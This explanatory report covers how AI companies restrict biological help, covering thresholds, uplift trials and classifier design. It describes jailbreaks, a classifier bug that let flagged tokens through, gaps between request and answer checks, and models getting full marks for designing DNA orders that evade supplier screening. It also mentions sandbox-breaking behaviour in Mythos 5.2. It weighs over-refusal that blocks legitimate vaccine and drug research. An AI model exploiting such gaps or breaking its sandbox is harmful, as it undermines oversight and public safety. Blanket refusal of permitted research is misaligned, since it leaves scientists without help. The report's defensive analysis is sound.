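# Blocking help with biological weapons: what it costs AI companies and how well it works

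## Why AI companies restrict biological help, and which ones do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can explain biology, plan experiments and help work out why an experiment failed. Since 2025, several of the companies that build these models have blocked some of that help because people could use it to make weapons as well as medicines. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may both ask how to grow a virus, and it may be impossible to tell from the question which of them is asking.

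Some biological knowledge and work is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves medicine or science and also the making of weapons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said of the whole field that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. She was speaking in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

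A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, screening conversations, monitoring accounts, or restricting who can use the model. Screening usually relies on a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a forbidden category. The company can refuse a flagged request or send it to a less capable model, called a *fallback*. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and it is *universal* if it works on most questions in a field. Companies measure a safeguard's strength by paying or inviting people to attempt jailbreaks, a practice called *red-teaming*.

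### Four kinds of request

Anthropic's post places biology requests on a spectrum from plainly harmless, to very probably harmless but borderline, to dual-use, to plainly harmful. The classifier sets a cutoff somewhere on this spectrum, and every request on the harmful side goes to the weaker model.

Anthropic blocks clearly harmful and dual-use requests, along with some that are almost certainly harmless, as a safety margin whose width it chooses. When it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology, and the fallback also affected people who wanted to understand a symptom, read a lab result or study for a class. In August the company narrowed the margin and let most of those questions through. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, and it says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

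OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, draws the line in different places. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report published with the model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, has a category for weaponization, meaning help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading DNA suppliers' screening of orders. A separate category, high-risk dual use, covers any help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilize or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this includes vaccine and drug research. General explanations and conceptual overviews count as low-risk dual use. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, so a virologist who asks about a protocol may get an accurate but general answer without the practical detail. Both companies knowingly block work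 that they expect to be mostly legitimate.

### The users whom companies fear

Companies try to estimate *uplift*, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the baseline. It gives biology special attention for two reasons. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and ordinary lab equipment have lowered the material barriers that used to stop amateurs, so know-how is now a larger share of the barriers that remain.

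Most of the early safeguards were aimed at novices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Mass killing takes both motive and ability. The few people able to release a plague are highly trained, have careers to lose, and rarely want to do it, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and discipline. A model that could guide an average person through a long technical process over weeks or months, as tech support does with a computer fault, would give the ability to people who already have the motive.

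Amodei also considers the objection that society could stop attackers elsewhere, for instance at the companies that make DNA to order. He favours mandatory screening there but notes that no US federal rule requires it, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He thinks the best objection is that an attack that takes months of patient work and may infect the attacker might not appeal to the unstable individuals in question. He grants that this could be true but calls it "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to appear only once among millions of people over several years. That reply depends on the harm being enormous, since a very low probability of a less harmful attack would be reassuring.

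A trained scientist needs less help than a novice and could do more with what the model adds. OpenAI's formal threshold concerns novices, but its outside experts persuaded it to also guard against a model that helps specialists create, modify and deploy known threats. Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for helping specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* critiques the company's assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model. According to the review, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the open question is whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or speed up their work.

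Anthropic later added state weapons programmes to its public reasons for restricting biological help. Its 2025 protections were meant to stop attackers up to "sophisticated non-state" groups. By August 2026, it was citing the US Intelligence Community's judgement, in its annual threat assessment, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Anthropic argued that access to frontier models could accelerate these programmes.

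Which of these users a company wants to stop affects which legitimate users the block hinders. A novice needs guidance through a long sequence of steps that a professional mostly knows already, so a fairly narrow filter can target that guidance. A state laboratory wants the same expert research help that a pharmaceutical company wants to buy. Anthropic's safeguards widened between 2025 and 2026 as its stated concerns shifted toward more expert users, though it says they were extremely broad at Fable 5's launch because it did not yet have a more precise classifier and building one would have delayed the release.

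Not everyone agrees that the danger is this large. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had reached no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, though he also thought they were unprepared for it. Anthropic itself considers a biological attack a low-probability, high-impact event and mentions a "healthy debate" among its staff about the size of the risk.

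### Which companies have adopted safeguards

Anthropic acted first among the companies in the table below. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) covers the launch of Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic requires these when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that the company sets in advance. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. According to the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the classifiers aim to stop extended, end-to-end help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

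OpenAI followed within weeks. It announced layered protections in June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, and in July launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. As Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI too lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. (The tests behind both decisions are the subject of the next section.)

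xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has a more tangled record. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's strong biology scores as the reason for putting narrow filters against bioweapons help on "all product surfaces". xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, claims that the input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. Then in July SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) announced that the company does not restrict "any legitimate use case" and never falls back to another model, while still describing weapons filters that "may" be present. The next release narrows the wording again: SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* puts the filters on "some deployment surfaces" and does not name them.

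The claim about legitimate use is hard to reconcile with the company's own test results. On an internal test of the most sensitive dual-use questions, which the Grok 4.6 card describes as non-malicious, Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. So xAI does restrict dual-use biology, at least through refusals, and it differs from Anthropic in the scope of that restriction.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing the companies' published safeguards, found that DeepMind used classifiers but had released almost no information about them, not even whether they block bad outputs. By September 2026, according to The Irish Times, DeepMind was monitoring accounts and running a *trusted access* programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The essay also calls xAI's early claims of near-perfect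 refusal dubious.

| Company | First dated step | Safeguards at that point | Position in August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers against a narrow class of weapons help | Fable 5 hands dual-use biology to a weaker model |
| OpenAI | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | Refusal training, screening of all the agent's traffic, account bans | Dual-use training, monitoring, trusted access |
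| xAI | August 2025, Grok 4 | Topical filters on all product surfaces | Grok 4.6: refusal training, with filters on some surfaces |
| Google DeepMind | In place by September 2026, possibly much earlier | Classifiers, with few published details | Monitoring and trusted access, as The Irish Times reported |

Anthropic has since released its strongest models in two versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that anyone can use Fable but only members of the trusted access programmes can use Mythos. The successor to Mythos 5.1, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open only to vetted organisations.

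### What "voluntary" means

Laws mostly don't specify which biological questions these companies must block. Anthropic and OpenAI follow policies they wrote themselves. Those policies are binding in a sense, since Anthropic says it is "required" to apply its protections once a model reaches the threshold, but the company that wrote the policy also judges whether a model has reached it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it said "we may remove or adjust" them if further testing showed the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic also made its own decision to change Fable 5's protections in August 2026, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Amodei writes that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, and the state laws he supports, in California and New York, mainly require disclosure.

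Voluntary screening is also limited to models that a company runs on its own computers. Once a company releases an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, users can run it without the screening.

### The kinds of cost

Every classifier adds to the *inference cost*, the cost of the computing used to answer users' requests rather than to train the model. Amodei puts the addition at close to 5% of the total for some of Anthropic's models. Classifiers can also delay a release. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have held Fable 5 back by weeks or months. It avoided the wait by blocking nearly all biology requests at launch, which left its customers without that help.

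pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, then faced a backlash when researchers learned that it rerouted biology questions to an older model. Anthropic's own scientists were in a better position than these customers. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company presented results from its Mythos and Opus models but acknowledged that it still blocked life science research in its most capable model.

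Trusted access is the intended remedy, but it adds the cost of vetting applicants. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use, and still blocks weaponization requests from those it approves. Researchers who don't want to apply, or who are rejected, can switch to a rival that blocks less. SpaceXAI's boast that it never falls back to other models seems aimed at these researchers. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, and all end up less safe.

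Anthropic and xAI disagree about how to weigh the harm of blocking legitimate requests. Anthropic accepted a high rate of false positives because a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) treats refusing too much and aiding malicious use as "equally serious" risks, because refusals hamper doctors, researchers and outbreak-monitoring programmes. Neither company's post estimates how likely an attack is, and without an estimate it is difficult to say which company has the balance right.

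## How a company decides that a model needs restricting

A company decides whether to restrict a model by testing what it can do and comparing the results with a capability threshold. It adds safeguards if the model has reached the threshold or if the company cannot tell, and it does not need to estimate how likely an attack is. Anthropic describes these steps in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. It tests several versions of a model during training, then judges the one it intends to release, taking into account the trend across the earlier versions. The evidence comes from automated tests, experts who probe the model, and trials that compare people with and without access to it. Most of the human testing uses a *helpful-only* version, from which Anthropic has removed the safeguards, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities.

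### What the thresholds cover

Companies define each threshold by a kind of user and a kind of weapon. Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold applied to people with basic technical training and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI makes a similar division between "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

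| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
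| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Actors with limited resources | Causing mass casualties |

These definitions give no figure for how much help counts as significant, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions. Companies can also use different baselines. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's trials compare it with today's internet.

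### Tests of knowledge

Automated tests are the cheapest to run. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, often from an image. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio designed the test and tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching online. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic. The company also sets two long tasks that cover acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

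Anthropic needs different tests for novel weapons, ones that a model can't answer from published work. It runs one with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment it knows nothing about. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th percentile of these people at prediction and the 75th at design. Anthropic considers this skill necessary for designing dangerous sequences but far from sufficient.

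Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a knowledge test is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. They think SecureBio's test is the most informative of the common ones. Another test measures whether a model can find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol instead. By mid-2025, models scored close to the maximum on most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

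### Experts who probe the model

Anthropic also asks specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They rate that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

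A second exercise used a defensive task to test whether the model could replace scarce expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

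Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That conclusion is in some tension with its finding that Mythos 5.1 can't substitute for the specialists in the CB-2 definition. However, the definition refers to world-leading specialists, and those in this exercise may not have been at that level.

The finding depends mainly on the errors that experts noticed. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. It accepted whatever framing the user gave and offered optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Sometimes it misreported the conclusions of real papers. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic says its confidence in the finding is modestly lower because the helpful-only version may have these weaknesses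 to a greater degree than the released model.

### Trials of uplift

An uplift trial tests the threshold more directly, because it measures what people achieve with the model. In the trials Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, adds that each group had 8 to 10 members and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The participants with Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

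The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies. But Ho and Berg mention an earlier one that accompanied Meta's Llama 3 model and also tested people on paper.

Anthropic had set a fivefold improvement over the control group as the threshold for significant additional risk in this trial. Ho and Berg point out that the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the grading rubric. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed rubric for a bioweapons plan would help an attacker, but that doesn't explain leaving out the range.

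Later trials used harder tasks. In one, participants tried to write a virology protocol with help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, in *RSP Evaluations*, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so either a model's general ability does not fully determine how much it helps with this kind of task, or the trial is too noisy to distinguish between similar models.

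There is less evidence on whether models help trained scientists foresee a new threat. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had a rare chance to test this before the publication of a report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he asked biologists with graduate training to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of *E. coli*. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 were no more accurate than those who used web search. The study was very small, and its model is now several generations old.

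### Why the first decisions were precautionary

When Anthropic and OpenAI first activated these safeguards in 2025, both called the step precautionary. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

Failing to rule out a risk is a much weaker finding than showing that it exists, partly because a company with poor tests may be unable to rule out anything. Ho and Berg conclude that the companies' tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they also conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its protections, because the tests could not exclude that possibility.

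In September 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it "conservatively" treats its models as having passed. It also says that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of effort, but it gives Anthropic little reason to find out whether the CB-1 safeguards are necessary.

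Anthropic treats doubt about CB-2 differently. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under its 2025 reasoning, that much doubt might have been enough to treat the threshold as reached. Anthropic instead left the formal finding at "not crossed" but widened the safeguards.

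### The latest determinations

As a result, models in the same formal category now have different restrictions. In a summary page updated in October, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and finds that none of them reaches CB-2. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower safeguards that Anthropic built for Opus 5, which target help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has the same broader safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and these also restrict dual-use research.

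The amount of testing also differs. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, a small model, and reasoned that it must be below CB-2 because it was less capable than several other models below CB-2. Experts probed Opus 5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and had similar weaknesses, including a tendency to rely on papers' abstracts and so misrepresent their findings.

Anthropic released the next pair in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as again one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

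Anthropic again found that the model did not reach CB-2. According to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams again had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports that teams had produced with Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

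These two measures conflict, since the model saves far more time than its predecessor but the plans remain impractical. Anthropic gives more weight to the impracticality of the plans. thezvi agrees that the model does not cross the threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that does cross it.

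*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* starts from the same difficulty. It notes that Anthropic added protections to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the risk of novel weapons, even though the company found that both models fell short of CB-2. The paper proposes formal warning levels below the threshold, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would make decisions easier to predict. Whether a model gets the narrow or the broad safeguards matters more to a biologist than its CB-1 label, and Anthropic currently makes that choice without a published threshold.

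### Does the help matter in a laboratory?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers and plans. Sceptics think the real obstacles are physical, and that improving a written plan would not remove them. Some stress skills that people learn only by doing, such as recognising from a subtle visual cue that a reaction is ready. Others point to infrastructure. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that making a synthetic virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice.

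Both points have partial answers. Many people already have access to such laboratories, and Ho and Berg find that virologists do not generally rank hands-on skill far above the other barriers. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic takes this as a hint that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many suppose. The same result could mean that beginners don't need a model for simple procedures, and eight people are too few to settle either question.

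A much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, which is too few to show whether the models helped. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from about a fifth to almost three, so the models could have made novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances.

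Laboratory trials also have biases that a larger sample would not remove. Ho and Berg note that a trial may overstate uplift if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or if the practice task is too easy. It may understate uplift because real attackers could spend much longer than participants and might be more determined. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026, so the best direct evidence concerns models about a year older than those companies are now restricting.

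Amodei thinks the sceptics have been retreating. In 2023, he writes, they argued that everything an attacker needed was already on Google, which he says was never true of the practical know-how. Later they argued that models could supply theory but could not help someone through the whole process. He replies that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. Hong and colleagues tested models from the same period and found no such effect, although their uncertainty interval includes a doubling. Anthropic's published trials from that time graded written plans, so both results could be right if models improve a novice's plans much more than their lab work.

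Another objection to restricting models is that society should control the materials instead. The gaps that Amodei points out in the screening of DNA orders are a reason to do both. Some further support comes from a test in which Anthropic asks models to design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but it and the other models got full marks for evading screening. They lost marks on whether the fragments would assemble and work. Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect what would happen in practice and plans to drop the test, so they are only weak evidence that screening may become less reliable as models improve.

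### Who checks the companies' judgement

Ho and Berg see a conflict of interest when companies test their own models, since a company that finds a dangerous ability faces extra work and friction. They would trust tests by outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, more. They also found large differences in effort between companies. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. They found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025.

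In its review of the Mythos 5.1 determination, MCNAIR agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but considers the evidence thin. The decision depended on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimate that this time was worth two to ten times the roughly $50 of computing that Anthropic allowed the model per attempt. If they are right, a determined user with a larger budget might get better results from the model than Anthropic did.

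MCNAIR's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic verified the biological finding, although the company gave outside testers access to the model for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. Outsiders did take part in the biological tests. Consultants at Frontier Design Group helped run the crop exercise, and independent experts graded it. But that is different from reviewing all the unpublished evidence and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion. SecureBio has done something closer to this for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports, and MCNAIR wants the same for every major release. Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as having tested Mythos 5.2 before release. It does not specify whether any of them reviewed the CB-2 decision.

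Governments have no settled procedure for deciding when a model needs restricting either. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, after informal warnings that the model's safeguards might not be robust. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in the same way if a model gained dangerous biological capabilities, a threat they understand less well.

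## How biological requests are screened and blocked

A company that restricts a model usually uses several safeguards. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a detailed protocol for growing a virus. The company has trained the model to refuse some such requests. Separately, a classifier checks the request, and then the answer as the model writes it. If the classifier flags either one, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal or passes the request to a weaker model. The company may then review the user's account.

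No layer catches everything, so the layers work best together when they miss different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers. If the two had very similar weaknesses, a prompt that got past one would probably get past the other.

### Refusals by the model itself

OpenAI tests its models' own refusals separately from the classifiers and other layers that have to handle what the models miss. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that the model responded safely to 92% of a set of difficult prompts, compared with 83% for the older o3 model. The prompts came from red-teamers with relevant doctorates who were trying to extract forbidden biological help. A safe response could be a refusal or a general answer without practical detail.

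GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.8% on severe biological requests and 97.0% on dual-use ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on different prompts, so the scores don't show how much Astra improved on it. Astra wrongly refused about 2.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting that the company can switch on in high-risk situations, which makes the model withhold detail on more dual-use topics.

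A jailbreak can bypass a trained refusal because the refusal is part of the model that the jailbreak manipulates. Companies therefore add classifiers that can stop an answer even when the model does not refuse.

### Checks on the request and the answer

The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 check the user's latest message as well as files, web search results, the model's memory of earlier conversations and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

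Checking the answer is harder because users expect to see it appear as the model writes it. Anthropic first handled this with a classifier that scores the answer again after every token, which is a word or part of a word (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). If the score passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer. The classifier has to estimate from the opening of an answer whether the whole will be harmful, and the system can't take back what the user has already seen.

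Blocking also depends on the software around the classifier. During red-teaming of an early version, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this error.

### How Anthropic makes a classifier

Anthropic calls these systems constitutional classifiers because it trains them using a *constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. In an example about chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include buying or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted ones include common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would be more likely to block anything that resembled the forbidden subject.

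A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to each one. Another model removed any refusals. To make the examples more varied, they translated and paraphrased them, changed the instructions around them and applied known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks.

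Finally, the researchers added a large pool of harmless material from contractors and trained language models on the whole collection. Each training example for the classifier that checks answers has one label, harmful or harmless, for the complete answer. At each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Training reduces the gap between that estimate and the label.

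This method lets Anthropic change what it blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples. In August 2026, it did this to narrow the range of biology blocked for Fable 5. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

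The examples are still artificial, and a classifier that does well on them may do worse on what customers actually type. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), suggests training on data that looks more like real traffic.

### Choosing the cut-off

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a cut-off chosen by the company. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The table below shows this trade-off with invented numbers for a classifier that screens 10,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful.

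| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | Harmful share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 600 | 1 | 3% |
| Medium (0.5) | 150 | 4 | 10% |
| High (0.8) | 20 | 10 | 33% |

Most blocked requests are harmless even at the high cut-off, because so few of the 10,000 were harmful. A company that wants to catch nearly all the harmful requests has to block many harmless ones for each harmful one.

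Companies weigh false positives and false negatives differently. Cunningham and colleagues started by limiting false positives. For most of their comparisons, they set each classifier's cut-off to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. OpenAI put more weight on avoiding false negatives. It reported in the GPT-5 system card that it had tuned its screening to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, and acknowledged that the screening would sometimes block safe uses.

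The WildChat standard is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how often a biologist would be blocked. Most people don't ask chatbots about virology, so a classifier could block a large share of virology questions and still flag only one conversation in a thousand.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic was trying to build one when it retrained Fable 5's classifier.

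The error counts also depend on what the rules forbid. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content that its rules do not cover. Fable 5's rules cover dual-use biology, so when the classifier stops a vaccine researcher's virology question, Anthropic can count the block as correct, even though the researcher would probably call it a mistake.

### Judging an answer together with its question

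The 2025 system used two separate classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer. The answer classifier did not receive the request. This was a weakness because an answer can look innocent by itself but mean something different to a person who knows the question. In further testing, Anthropic found that people could exploit this gap.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the question. It first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. The system stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

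The change needed no new training method, because the classifier Anthropic had built for requests also worked on whole exchanges. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. But Anthropic was now using a larger model to check answers, which made screening about 50% more expensive.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore screened everything with a small classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. A flag from the small classifier only triggers a closer check, so Anthropic can set the cut-off low and tolerate many false positives at this stage.

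In an early version, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Because the small classifier ran on every exchange, it accounted for roughly 77% of the cost of screening. To save much more, the researchers needed a far cheaper initial check.

Their final design replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which uses calculations that the chatbot has already made. The researchers tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live system. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about 5 in every 10,000 exchanges would be blocked.

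Two-stage screening has one unavoidable weakness. If the cheap check misses a harmful exchange, the better classifier never sees it.

### How the probe works

As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, one list for each of its layers. These numbers represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a simple formula that converts them into an estimate of harm:

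```
p(t) = σ( w · a(t) + b )
```

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t from all the layers, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. The function σ converts this total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds good values for w and b.

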